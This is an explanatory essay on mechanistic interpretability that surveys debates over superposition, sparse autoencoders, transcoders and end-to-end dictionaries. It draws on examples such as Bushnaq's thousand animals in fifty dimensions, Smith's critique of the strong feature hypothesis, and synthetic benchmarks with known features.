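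The square comes from interference between features. Randomly chosen directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. With k features active, these overlaps can shift a reading by up to about k/√d, so d must grow with k² to keep the error constant. The total number of features matters much less because the required d depends on it only logarithmically, so superposition remains possible even if a projection has to recover every feature.

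Garg and colleagues also show that "the direction of a feature" can mean two different things. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and "happy" adds (1, 1). These directions overlap a great deal, but a neuron with weights (1, −1) recovers the cat value exactly, and one with weights (0, 1) recovers the happy value. Each feature has one vector that writes it and another that reads it. Exact recovery requires each reading vector to be at right angles to the other features' writing vectors. Sparse autoencoders also have an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each latent, and there has been some confusion about which is the true feature. If Garg and colleagues are right, there may be no single true direction. The two vectors have to point in nearly the same direction only if both have a length close to 1.

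There is good evidence that some representations are approximately sums of others. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of an image with an elephant and a pink ball. The image's representation is close to the sum of the representations for the elephant and the ball. But because an elephant and a ball are separate objects, the example leaves open whether "elephant" and "grey" should both have a term in the sum, which is the question Bushnaq's counterexample concerns.

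### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Bushnaq imagines a language model with a thousand features for animals. Each feature is a single number, is rarely active, and has its own direction. All the animal directions lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace of the activation space, and fifty directions for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length span the same subspace. Each animal is therefore both a feature with its own direction and a particular setting of the fifty attributes.

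In the animal-drawing network, the later layers read only attribute features. In this model, some circuits read animal features, for instance to look up facts about elephants, and others read attribute features. One of the latter applies the rule that a furry animal in the room may cause trouble for people with allergies. Another reads size, which the model also uses for houses and economies. The model uses both sets of features as variables in its computation.

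Write α for the strength of an animal, d for its direction, β for the value of an attribute and e for its direction. The activation vector in this part of the space is then equal to either of two sums:

h = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₁₀₀₀d₁₀₀₀

h = β₁e₁ + β₂e₂ + … + β₅₀e₅₀

Each sum equals the whole vector h, so adding them gives 2h. Halving every coefficient brings the total back to h, but then the "elephant" latent has a value of 0.5 when the model's own circuits read 1. Bushnaq argues that no dictionary built from all 1,050 directions can have the model's own values as its coefficients.

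One could instead keep the coefficients and halve the lengths of the directions, which gives the same sum with the right numbers, but standard autoencoders fix those lengths at 1. Halving them also wouldn't remove the more serious problem, which appears when a researcher draws a diagram of the model's computation.

In such a diagram, every latent is a node, and an edge connects it to each neuron it affects. Consider a neuron that reads the elephant direction, and call that direction d_E. If only an elephant is present, the halved sum gives

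d_E·h = ½α_E + ½(β₁ d_E·e₁ + β₂ d_E·e₂ + … + β₅₀ d_E·e₅₀).

Half of the neuron's input comes from the elephant latent. The other half comes in small portions from the fifty attributes, although the neuron is simply reading one direction. A neuron that reads size has the same problem on a larger scale, because all thousand animals have a size. Leaving aside the faint interference between different animals, the three dictionaries compare as follows:

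| Dictionary | Edges into a neuron that reads "elephant" | Edges into a neuron that reads "size" |
|---|---|---|
| Animals only | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attributes only | 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | 51 | 1,001 |

On any one input, only the animals present contribute through their edges, so with the animal dictionary, the size neuron would seem to depend on a different small set of animals each time.

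A sparse autoencoder would probably return the animals, for the same reason that it combines "red" and "triangle" into a single "red triangle" feature. The animals-only diagram makes fact lookup look simple but makes everything that involves attributes hard to follow. It is also usually longer. By the counts in the table, the attribute dictionary produces fewer edges overall unless neurons that read animals outnumber those that read attributes by more than about twenty to one.

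Another commenter suggested choosing the simplest description separately for each input. An ordinary rabbit would be described as "rabbit", and an especially cute one as "rabbit" plus a little "cute". This gives short descriptions of the activation vectors. But a neuron that reads cuteness also reads the cuteness of rabbits in general, so the "cute" latent still doesn't have the value the neuron reads.

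Bushnaq suspected that real models often have this structure, because they seem to consist of many circuits and he saw little reason for all of them to use the same set of directions. His overall guess was that the projection assumption is mostly correct but the single-number and sum assumptions are not. He proposed splitting up the weights first and then seeing which directions the resulting circuits read. In this example, that would reveal both the animals and the attributes.

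### Is an elephant made of attributes a concept?

David Chanin, another interpretability researcher, objected that this model has no real concept of an elephant, only a collection of attributes that usually occur together. A model with a proper concept could distinguish a tiny, furry, pink, trunkless elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. In Bushnaq's model, an elephant and a rabbit with the same fifty attribute values have identical activation vectors. Chanin therefore saw the animals as another case of "red triangle". The attributes are the base units because they can vary freely, and a good dictionary should find them and leave out their combinations.

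Bushnaq accepted that the model cannot set all fifty attributes arbitrarily and still keep track of the animal, but he argued that it can represent an unusual elephant by adding an attribute to it. Suppose for simplicity that every animal is above or below average on each attribute by the same amount. That amount must be 1/√50, or about 0.14, for an animal's vector to have length 1. Let h be the elephant direction plus a "tiny" direction, which points the opposite way to size. An elephant is above average in size, so the dot product of the two directions is about −0.14. A neuron that reads "elephant" and one that reads "tiny" would each receive about 0.86 instead of 1, which is slightly off but easy to recognise.

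This differs from giving the model a new species that looks like a small elephant, which Bushnaq called an exampledon. With the simplified numbers above, an exampledon agrees with an elephant on 49 attributes and differs on one. Its overlap with the elephant direction is (49 − 1)/50, or 0.96, and the "tiny" neuron receives only 0.14. The model can therefore distinguish a species that is small by nature from an elephant described as tiny.

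With this method, the model can add only about seven attributes at a time, because seven overlaps of 0.14 add up to about 1, which in the worst case is as large as the reading itself. Bushnaq pointed out that a model with random directions and no meaningful attributes would have the same limit. This is a fair reply to the demand for arbitrary combinations, which no scheme with a thousand features in fifty dimensions can meet.

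The figure of 0.14 is the typical overlap between two directions chosen at random, but animals are not random collections of attributes, and similar animals overlap much more. Suppose an elephant and a rhinoceros agree on 45 of the fifty attributes. Their overlap is (45 − 5)/50, or 0.8, so a plain projection for "elephant" would respond strongly to every rhinoceros. A neuron with a high threshold could still tell them apart, but the projection assumption would hold only roughly. The example therefore works best when the attributes are meaningful but the animals are spread out almost at random.

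A third participant supported Chanin with an example about fine-tuning, in which further training teaches a finished model something new. Suppose the model learns which animals' names score highly in Scrabble and stores this as an additional attribute. An old circuit encoding that elephants are afraid of mice still responds to "grey and big and mammal" and so on. A new circuit responds to the same list plus "scores highly in Scrabble". An interpretability tool that labelled the old combination "elephant" would now have to account for two combinations. If the model had a separate core for "elephant", both circuits would use that same core.

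Bushnaq replied that an ordinary elephant direction could also shift during fine-tuning, leaving old and new circuits with slightly different versions. A good tool should show two related features rather than one. The difference would indeed be small at first. Adding one attribute to fifty leaves the old and new directions with an overlap of √(50/51), or 0.99. After fifty new attributes, the overlap would be about 0.71, and calling both directions "elephant" would start to hide a real difference.

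Bushnaq also offered a version of the model in which elephants do have a core. The animals occupy a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty in which each animal has a random label. He thought the same problem would arise, but this depends on what the circuits read. If they read only the label, a dictionary of attributes and labels describes them well, with one edge from the elephant label to the elephant neuron and one from size to the size neuron. If they read the whole elephant vector, the dictionary again needs fifty edges from the attributes to the elephant neuron.

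Training could favour neurons that read the whole animal vector or neurons that read only its label. Suppose half of the squared length of each animal vector is label and half is attributes. A neuron that reads the whole vector receives 1 from an elephant and typically about 0.1 from an unrelated animal. A neuron that reads only the label receives 0.71 and about 0.1, which is a weaker signal. But a rhinoceros that shares 45 attributes with an elephant gives about 0.4 to the first neuron and still only about 0.1 to the second. Reading the whole vector is therefore better for distinguishing elephants from unrelated animals such as parrots, but reading the label is better when the circuit has to distinguish them from rhinoceroses. Chanin allowed that a circuit might learn to select "elephant + grey" if a pink elephant never came up in training.

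Bushnaq is still right that an activation vector need not be the sum of the features a network uses, even if a projection can recover every one of them. Chanin is right that "elephant" in the original example is shorthand for fifty numbers, and he can reserve the word "concept" for something more independent, but the shorthand can still matter to the computation. If a hundred circuits all read the same combination, a diagram that spells it out a hundred times is accurate but very hard to follow. A better diagram would collect the fifty attributes in one "elephant" node and connect the hundred circuits to it. The attributes would still be basic, as Chanin wanted, but the nodes would no longer correspond to directions that add up to the activation vector. Whether language models contain many such combinations is an empirical question that the example can't settle.

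### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, had already questioned a larger set of these assumptions in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, published on 2 August 2024. He criticizes the combination of two claims. The first, the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that directions represent all or nearly all of the features a network uses. The second, monosemanticity, is that each of these directions has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

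Smith argues that the claims are independent. A program that repeats a step several times needs a counter, and a network might store one along a direction. The direction would have a simple role in the computation but correspond to nothing in the input or output, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably not understand it. A network could also represent only intelligible things, but in a format more complicated than a sum of directions.

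A common response is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that networks learn from the same world as people and should arrive at similar concepts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, contrast it with an earlier review's warning that there is no principled reason for features to be intelligible to people, and that they could become less so as models grow. Standard practice makes it hard to tell which view is right. Researchers often judge a dictionary by how many of its latents they can explain from the texts that activate them, so a latent that tracks an important variable counts against the dictionary if they can't explain it.

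Even familiar concepts are less simple than they look. Smith asks whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". He also doubts that a latent has one fixed meaning. When he examined small language models with sparse autoencoders, some latents seemed to represent a noun's grammatical number within a particular circuit, but the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. He concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which can differ between circuits. Likewise, the model in Bushnaq's example uses its size direction for animals, houses and economies.

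The other half of Smith's argument concerns what a network does without representing it. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a formula in a spreadsheet cell, from tacit ones, which are only dispositions to behave in certain ways. A chess player probably has some representation of the board in mind, but need not consult an internal statement of how a knight moves. If every rule required an explicit representation, the player would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end, so at some point a system must act correctly without consulting a rule.

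*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* applies this to AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers one move to another because the positions that move leads to, deep in the search, are better on average. The program must represent its choice somewhere, but perhaps no part of it represents the reason. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, but he uses the example to show that a system can pursue a goal effectively without an internal variable that stands for the goal.

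Sparse autoencoders have particular difficulty with a rule that a network applies in the same way on every input, because they find units by how activation vectors vary from one input to another. Such a rule can be entirely in the weights, and nothing in the activations needs to switch on for it. Its effects would be visible in the activations, but a dictionary could contain every direction the network uses and still have no entry for the rule.

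Smith's examples are less damaging to the idea that every variable is a direction. A search through chess positions still has intermediate variables, such as the value of each position it considers, and these could all be explicit. The examples do refute the idea that a list of variables is a complete explanation, because a researcher also needs the operations that connect them. Smith makes a related point about a feature for Arabic. A researcher who learns that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" knows something about the format of the information but not how the model computes it. The feature might depend on the alphabet alone or on grammar too, and these would be very different mechanisms.

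How much a feature-based account has to assume depends on its purpose. The weak hypothesis that many features are directions is enough for showing that a model contains some worrying representation, because that takes only one example. Guaranteeing that a model will never deceive requires a stronger assumption, because even a complete inventory of explicit features would not rule out a tendency to deceive that exists only in the model's overall behaviour.

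One commenter pointed out that a false linear representation hypothesis may look the same in experiments as a true one whose features people cannot understand, because in both cases a dictionary contains many latents that nobody can explain. Smith thought one could distinguish them by finding a structure that clearly does something in the algorithm but cannot be described as single directions. Another commenter asked whether ordinary MLP blocks were already examples. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, and said that toy-model research had introduced the alternative idea that MLP blocks approximately manipulate directions and that the rest behaves like noise. He thought the field had accepted this idea too readily, partly because sparse autoencoders soon found so many interpretable latents.

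Another reply gave a reason to expect directions in at least some places. If a network combines several properties in one layer, keeping each in its own part of the space helps prevent interference. If the network must also make a yes-or-no decision about one of them, the perpendicular to the boundary between yes and no is a direction. There is no such reason to expect single directions when a network combines properties without having to decide anything about them, and a property could then occupy several dimensions. The argument supports the weak hypothesis and also predicts where it should fail.

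Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He considered the regress fatal to any version that includes monosemanticity, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature understands the concept. This seems too strong, since a feature doesn't have to understand anything if simple operations on it produce the right behaviour, just as a variable called "width" doesn't have to understand pages. The regress does rule out the view that labels alone explain a model, but few researchers would defend that view if it were stated outright. Smith still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploration and approximate descriptions.

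### When a state represents something

Philosophers have spent decades on the closely related question of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. They usually begin with the idea that a representation carries information, so a state that represents giraffes should vary with the presence of giraffes. But carrying information is not enough, since a footprint carries information about a shoe without representing it to anyone. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a representation must also have the function of carrying its information and thereby help to produce appropriate behaviour.

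Research on whether language models have beliefs shows why both conditions matter. Several teams trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one team presented the result as the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some of these probes had learned properties that correlated with truth in the training examples but did not generalise. They also argued that a state is not a belief unless the system uses it as one. Marks and Tegmark later tested for such use by moving activations along the directions their probes had found. The models then treated false statements as true and vice versa.

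The philosopher Timo Freiesleben has proposed a definition of representation that Ronge and colleagues adopt as a working hypothesis. On this definition, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the output. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the model adds and removing it leaves the model unable to solve addition problems it could solve before.

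The giraffe latent in the animal-drawing network can pass this test, although the later layers use only the fifty attributes. The definition excludes mere correlations, but it doesn't distinguish a variable from a common setting of several variables. To do that, the use condition must apply to the latent itself, which would count as a feature only if the later layers treat giraffes in a way that doesn't follow from how they treat each attribute separately. The fact-lookup circuits in the thousand-animals model meet this stricter condition, but the drawing layers do not.

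Many philosophers add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. A frog that snaps at a small black pellet is in the state that normally goes with flies, so it is natural to say the frog has made a mistake. Suppose the drawing network is asked for an elephant, and the value for size comes out far too low while the other 49 values are correct. The vector then has one wrong attribute, which explains why the drawing shows a tiny elephant. But if the vector represents an animal, it could be a faulty elephant or a correct example of some unlisted animal, and nothing in the later layers settles which. In the thousand-animals model, a rhinoceros might trigger the elephant lookup and make the model produce a fact about elephants. That would be an error about animals, so "elephant" is plausibly one of the things that model represents.

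*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* also challenges the search for a single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists explain organisms in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. The paper proposes judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This weakens the case for requiring a single list of elementary units. It also fits the thousand-animals model, where animals are useful for explaining some circuits and attributes for explaining others. It offers less support for the list of animals in the drawing network, because nobody could predict the unicorn from that list.

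## Structure in the activations that the network does not use

In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research extended the giraffe critique to every method that decomposes the activations of one layer in isolation. These methods include sparse autoencoders, inspecting single neurons, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They all ignore what the network does with the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that such methods are likely to find features of the activations, when researchers want features of the model.

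They gave both phrases working definitions. Features of the activations are the units that give the shortest description of the activation vectors, in bits. Features of the model are the units that make the causal diagram of the whole network simplest, with few edges and separate clusters for circuits that do different things. In the thousand-animals model, using animals as the units gives a shorter description of the vectors, while using attributes usually gives a diagram with fewer edges.

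One can apply the first definition to a single layer. The second requires comparing diagrams of a whole network, and nobody can search all possible diagrams of a large model, so it describes the goal more than a procedure for reaching it.

### A curve that the network ignores

Suppose a network computes something from two numbers, x and y. In all of its data, the point (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the network has not learned this and treats the numbers as unrelated. The imagined printing program would be another example if every page in the recordings had A4 proportions, because the height would always be 1.41 times the width even though no instruction uses that ratio.

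Someone who studies the activations will find the curve, because it is really there. Storing x and y separately, each to one part in a thousand, takes about 20 bits per input. Storing the position along the curve takes 10 bits or a little more, plus a description of the curve that is stored only once. The curve is therefore a feature of the activations. But the network would do the same computation on a point far from the curve, so the curve is not part of its causal diagram.

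The example is closer to Sam Marks's worry about photographs of trees than to the drawing network, which had learned about giraffes. Marks expected training to leave few such patterns unlearned. Chughtai and Bushnaq stressed that real data reflect a huge number of statistical relationships in the world, only some of which a model of limited size can use. Fully understanding the activations could then be harder than understanding the model. Both points can be true, and neither establishes how many unused relationships are strong enough for an autoencoder to pick up.

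### Five hundred segments and a hundred directions

A network can also use a curve but divide it differently from the autoencoder. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a curve that winds through ten dimensions of activation space. An autoencoder with 500 latents covers it with 500 short segments. The network's later layers instead read 100 directions, which divide most of the curve more coarsely than the autoencoder does, but divide a few important parts much more finely.

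A token's position in a text is a realistic example. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that autoencoders trained on the earliest activations of the language model GPT-2 small find a set of latents for position. Suppose there are 1,000 positions and 500 latents, each covering two positions, while the network has one direction for each of the first 50 positions and another 50 directions for the remaining 950, each covering 19. The first 25 latents then merge positions that the network represents separately. The other 475 split positions that the network represents with the same direction, using nine or ten latents per direction. Doubling the number of latents, so that each covers one position, would separate the first 50 positions but split each of the later directions among 19 latents.

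The activations don't show that the early positions matter more, because that depends on what later layers do. The same is true of a two-by-two version of the coloured shapes, which Chughtai and Bushnaq also included.

### Ten neurons that compute x²

A network can produce unused structure itself, as a by-product of a computation. An MLP neuron can't square a number. It can only compute functions like ReLU(x − 1), which is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line, so a layer has to approximate x² by adding several of these. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer that uses ten neurons for this. Three are enough for inputs between 0 and 3:

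n₁ = ReLU(x), n₂ = ReLU(x − 1), n₃ = ReLU(x − 2)

output = n₁ + 2n₂ + 2n₃

| Input x | Activation vector (n₁, n₂, n₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

Between whole numbers the output is at most 0.25 too high. The output is the dot product of the activation vector with (1, 2, 2), and the next layer receives nothing else. Activity at right angles to (1, 2, 2) varies with the input but does not affect the output. For instance, changing the vector for 3 from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 1, 2) leaves the output at 9. With three neurons, two of the three independent directions have no effect, and with ten neurons, nine of the ten have none.

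Training an autoencoder on the three vectors in the table does not favor a latent along (1, 2, 2), the direction that matters. The sparsest solution is one latent along each vector, and a researcher could sensibly label these "one", "two" and "three". The latent for "three" comes closest to (1, 2, 2), with an overlap of 0.80, and the other two have overlaps of 0.60 and 0.33. One commenter pointed out that the gradient of the output, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each neuron, identifies the right direction immediately. In the small example, the gradient is (1, 2, 2) on every input. But the gradient depends on what the network does after the activations, and Chughtai and Bushnaq said a decomposition needs that information.

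With one function, a researcher could also read (1, 2, 2) off the output weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore scaled the example up to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions and writes the results into a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. This can work if the network needs only a few of the functions on any one input. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron serves twenty functions on average. Each function has a ten-dimensional subspace of the activation space, with perhaps one useful direction, and these subspaces overlap.

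The output weights turn 40,000 numbers into 10,000, so at least 30,000 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect the stream. Standard linear algebra can identify these dimensions. But the remaining 10,000 dimensions carry 80,000 overlapping results, which are much harder to tell apart.

An autoencoder would probably return directions that lie roughly within the ten-dimensional parts but miss the useful direction in each. Inspecting the texts that activate such a latent might not reveal the mistake. A function's by-products are active when the function is, so the texts would often share a recognisable theme. The researcher would end up with latents that almost make sense and seem to affect the next layer in very complicated ways.

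### Replies to the general argument

Several commenters accepted the examples but thought they were less of a problem than the authors supposed. One argued that the 500 segments and the composed latents contain the right information but divide it differently. Someone who finds latents for "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the model represents colours and shapes, and can combine the effects of the two latents to get the effect of red. The commenter added that the model doesn't use human concepts anyway, so researchers have to translate, and translations at more than one level of detail can be useful.

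The reply was that one could defend single neurons in the same way. Neuron activities reconstruct a layer without error, and every feature direction is a combination of neurons, but a decomposition is supposed to find which combinations the network uses. The commenter answered that latents people can understand are still far more useful than neurons they can't. That is a good reason to use autoencoders to find out what a model represents. But combining composed latents to recover the separate variables works only if the dictionary covers all the combinations of those variables. Two colours and two shapes make only four combinations, but the drawing network's fifty attributes make far too many to list.

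Another commenter thought that colour and shape could be discovered without looking at later layers. The vectors of the four coloured shapes are visibly sums of two independent parts, and a method that looked for such patterns as well as sparsity might find most of a network's features. The authors agreed that the pattern is visible but denied that this shows the network uses it. They noted that even an ordinary autoencoder sometimes finds the separate features. If every picture contains three colours and three shapes in all nine combinations, latents for the combinations have an L0 of 9, while separate latents for colours and shapes have an L0 of 6, so the separate latents are sparser. The network could still compute with the combinations, because nothing forces it to use the units with the lowest L0.

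The same commenter asked whether the post contained any conclusive argument against decomposing one layer at a time. The authors conceded that it did not, and said this was why they wrote only "may be doomed" in the title. The examples show that activations alone cannot always determine the network's units. They don't show how often this happens in trained models, or whether decomposing one layer is still a useful first step.

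Chughtai and Bushnaq suggested using weights to supplement or replace activations, and Apollo Research was already trying to decompose weights directly. A commenter objected that weights mean nothing without data. A network that separates A from B may be safe or dangerous, and nobody can tell which from its weights without knowing what A and B are. This is a strong argument against studying weights alone, but it doesn't support studying activations alone, since a method can use both.

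### Two ways to include information about use

Chughtai and Bushnaq exempted some existing methods from their main criticism, though they doubted that the basic versions would handle all of their examples. One is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed as a tool for tracing computations through MLP blocks. A transcoder looks like an autoencoder but has a different target. It takes the input h of an MLP block and predicts the block's output from a few latents:

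loss = ‖MLP(h) − (b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

It therefore has to capture what the block does with h, but can leave out anything in h that doesn't affect the block's output.

An end-to-end autoencoder uses information from all the later layers. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the rebuilt vector ĥ back into the network in place of h, run the remaining layers, and compare the new predictions p̂ with the original predictions p:

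loss = KL(p̂, p) + λ‖z‖₁

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. The network's weights stay fixed, so training changes only the autoencoder.

In the x² example, an end-to-end autoencoder needs just one latent, along (1, 2, 2). For an input of 3, it can reconstruct the vector as (1, 2, 2) instead of (3, 2, 1). This is a poor reconstruction, but the output is 9 either way. A transcoder for the same layer maps x directly to the output, which avoids the by-products, but it still needs several latents to approximate the curve. In the example with 500 segments, if later layers treat 19 positions alike, the end-to-end autoencoder can give all of them one latent without changing the predictions.

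Neither method solves the problem of the curve that the network doesn't use. A latent for one segment of the curve supplies the right x and the right y together, so the output is correct, and one active latent is sparser than two. A commenter similarly argued that a transcoder for a block that only rotates its input would divide the curve into the same segments as an autoencoder, and the authors agreed. Latents for whole animals would also remain. A single "giraffe" latent supplies all fifty attributes at the correct strengths, so the drawing is unchanged, and it is sparser than fifty separate latents. End-to-end training removes structure that later layers don't use, but it doesn't separate variables that those layers use separately.

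### What transcoders recover

Transcoders make the connections between latents easier to follow. If latent i in one block writes the direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later block reads with the encoder vector eⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ).

Only zᵢ depends on the input. The dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained. With ordinary autoencoders, one latent's effect on another passes through many nonlinear neurons, so a researcher may find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one text without knowing whether it does so in others, or whether English surnames would do the same. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random latents of each kind without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the autoencoder's, so the new target did not make the latents harder to understand.

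To test whether the latents match a network's real units, researchers need a network whose units they know. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and built its MLP blocks so that only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons contribute to each output. Every output is then a sum of eight vectors from a known list, exactly as an autoencoder assumes. They gave an autoencoder and a transcoder 8,192 latents each, of which 8 could be active at once, and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, between each vector on the list and the nearest learned direction. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder.

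The nearest of 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would score about 0.24, so the autoencoder found some of the real structure, but it missed a solution that fitted its assumptions perfectly. The transcoder did better even though it never received the vector it had to produce, and it still did better when Korznikov and colleagues changed the sparsity level and the design. But a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far from full recovery. The test also covers only the vectors that a block writes, and later blocks might read combinations of them.

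Modelling a computation also introduces a new kind of error. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different method from the block it imitates. His example is a block that returns the absolute value of every entry in its input, with two neurons for each entry:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 in the others, so that it made up 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra latent, with no counterpart in the block, that responds to this input and writes all three outputs at once. As with "red triangle", one active latent is sparser than three, and the input was frequent enough for this gain in sparsity to justify a separate latent. The repeated input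 is a simple example of structure in the data that the network does not use.

The two mechanisms respond differently to small changes. Near the repeated input, a small increase in the first entry of the block's input changes only the first output of the block, but it changes all three outputs of the transcoder. When Olah penalised such differences during training, the additional latent disappeared, although the latents for the three entries remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary and warns that superposition may make a perfect match undesirable in real models. Other designs leave more room for this kind of error. The latents of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy network that such a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum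 of single steps that gives the same behaviour.

Something similar may happen in larger models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their latents each closely match a single neuron of the original block. In late layers, these latents account for around half of all latent activity. They also respond to small changes much as the block does, while the other latents mostly do not.

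In another test, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of a block and added a learned linear correction. This reproduced the block's output less accurately than a transcoder but preserved the model's predictions better. They infer that some of the structure in transcoders is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly on the model's predictions, which a transcoder's loss does not include. The other latents are still meaningful, since the best transcoder latent responded to the phrase for about three quarters of 1,500 common two-word phrases, while single neurons almost never did. It remains unclear whether the model computes with these phrases as units.

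### What training on the output changes

Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder with one trained end-to-end on GPT-2 small. The two preserved the model's predictions about equally well when their reconstructions replaced the original activations halfway through the network. The ordinary autoencoder needed 69 active latents per token, and the end-to-end one needed 28. Much of what the ordinary autoencoder reconstructs therefore seems to matter little for the predictions.

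After the replacement, however, the activations in all later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary autoencoder, so the network may have computed the same predictions in a different way. Two training runs with different random starting points also produced quite different latents. Braun and colleagues therefore added a loss term that compares the activations in every later layer with the originals. This version needed 37 latents per token, gave similar latents in both runs, and changed the activations in later layers barely more than an ordinary autoencoder did. Its latents were at least as interpretable as an ordinary autoencoder's, judged by how well a language model could predict their activity from short descriptions.

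The comparison also revealed a direction that GPT-2 small barely uses. Near the end of the network, the activation vectors vary most along this direction. The first token of every text has an extreme value along it, while other tokens vary much less. When Braun and colleagues replaced the other tokens' values along this direction with values from unrelated texts, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tested this way.

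The ordinary autoencoder still reproduced this variation faithfully, and its dictionary contained a group of 593 latents that pointed partly away from the direction. The corresponding group in the improved end-to-end dictionary had two latents. The 593 latents were only about two per cent of the active dictionary, and some were interpretable. But PCA would rank this direction first, even though its exact value hardly matters for any token after the first.

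## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Braun and colleagues found one direction that GPT-2 small barely uses, but nobody has a complete list of the directions it does use, so researchers can't check a dictionary trained on it against the right answer. They have therefore looked for cases in which they know the answer in advance. Some generate activation vectors from directions they chose themselves. Others train autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, or hold part of an autoencoder at random values and see whether its scores fall.

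### Made-up data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started with 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated vectors as sums of a few of them. Some directions were used more often than others, but each was included independently of the rest. They trained four types of autoencoder on these vectors, with settings that matched the data, and checked how many of the directions each autoencoder recovered.

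Three of the four types, Matryoshka, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, yet their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the vectors. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each. A plain TopK autoencoder recovered 43 per cent of the directions, and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common. TopK at least could therefore find the directions, and it missed them mostly because the features' frequencies were unequal.

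A rough calculation shows how an autoencoder can reconstruct well with the wrong directions when its dictionary is much larger than the space. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about one third with it. Subtracting the component along that direction leaves about 89 per cent of the vector's squared length. Ten such steps leave about 30 per cent, so ten well-chosen random directions explain around 70 per cent of the variance. A real encoder's selection is less accurate, but its directions have also had some training.

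The directions in this experiment may be more crowded than those in a real model. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each has a neighbour at a cosine of about 0.35. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where that cosine is about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google.

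Their data are more realistic in other ways. Some features tend to occur together, and others form trees, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" only when "animal" is. On average, 34 features are active at once. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of dictionaries for language models.

Autoencoders did fairly well on this more realistic test, though Korznikov and colleagues had expected such a test to be harder than theirs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each latent with its closest true feature and measured how well the activity of one predicted that of the other. Their measure, F1, penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the right answers reached 0.974, so a linear method could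 read the features almost perfectly.

How well an autoencoder reconstructed the vectors was again a poor guide to the quality of its latents. The Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents but reconstructed the vectors rather badly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which pick one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before picking the next, reconstructed best but matched the true features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed better but their latents got worse. The calculation above, which used the same step-by-step procedure, shows that this happens because it is easier to find some direction that reduces the error when the space is more crowded.

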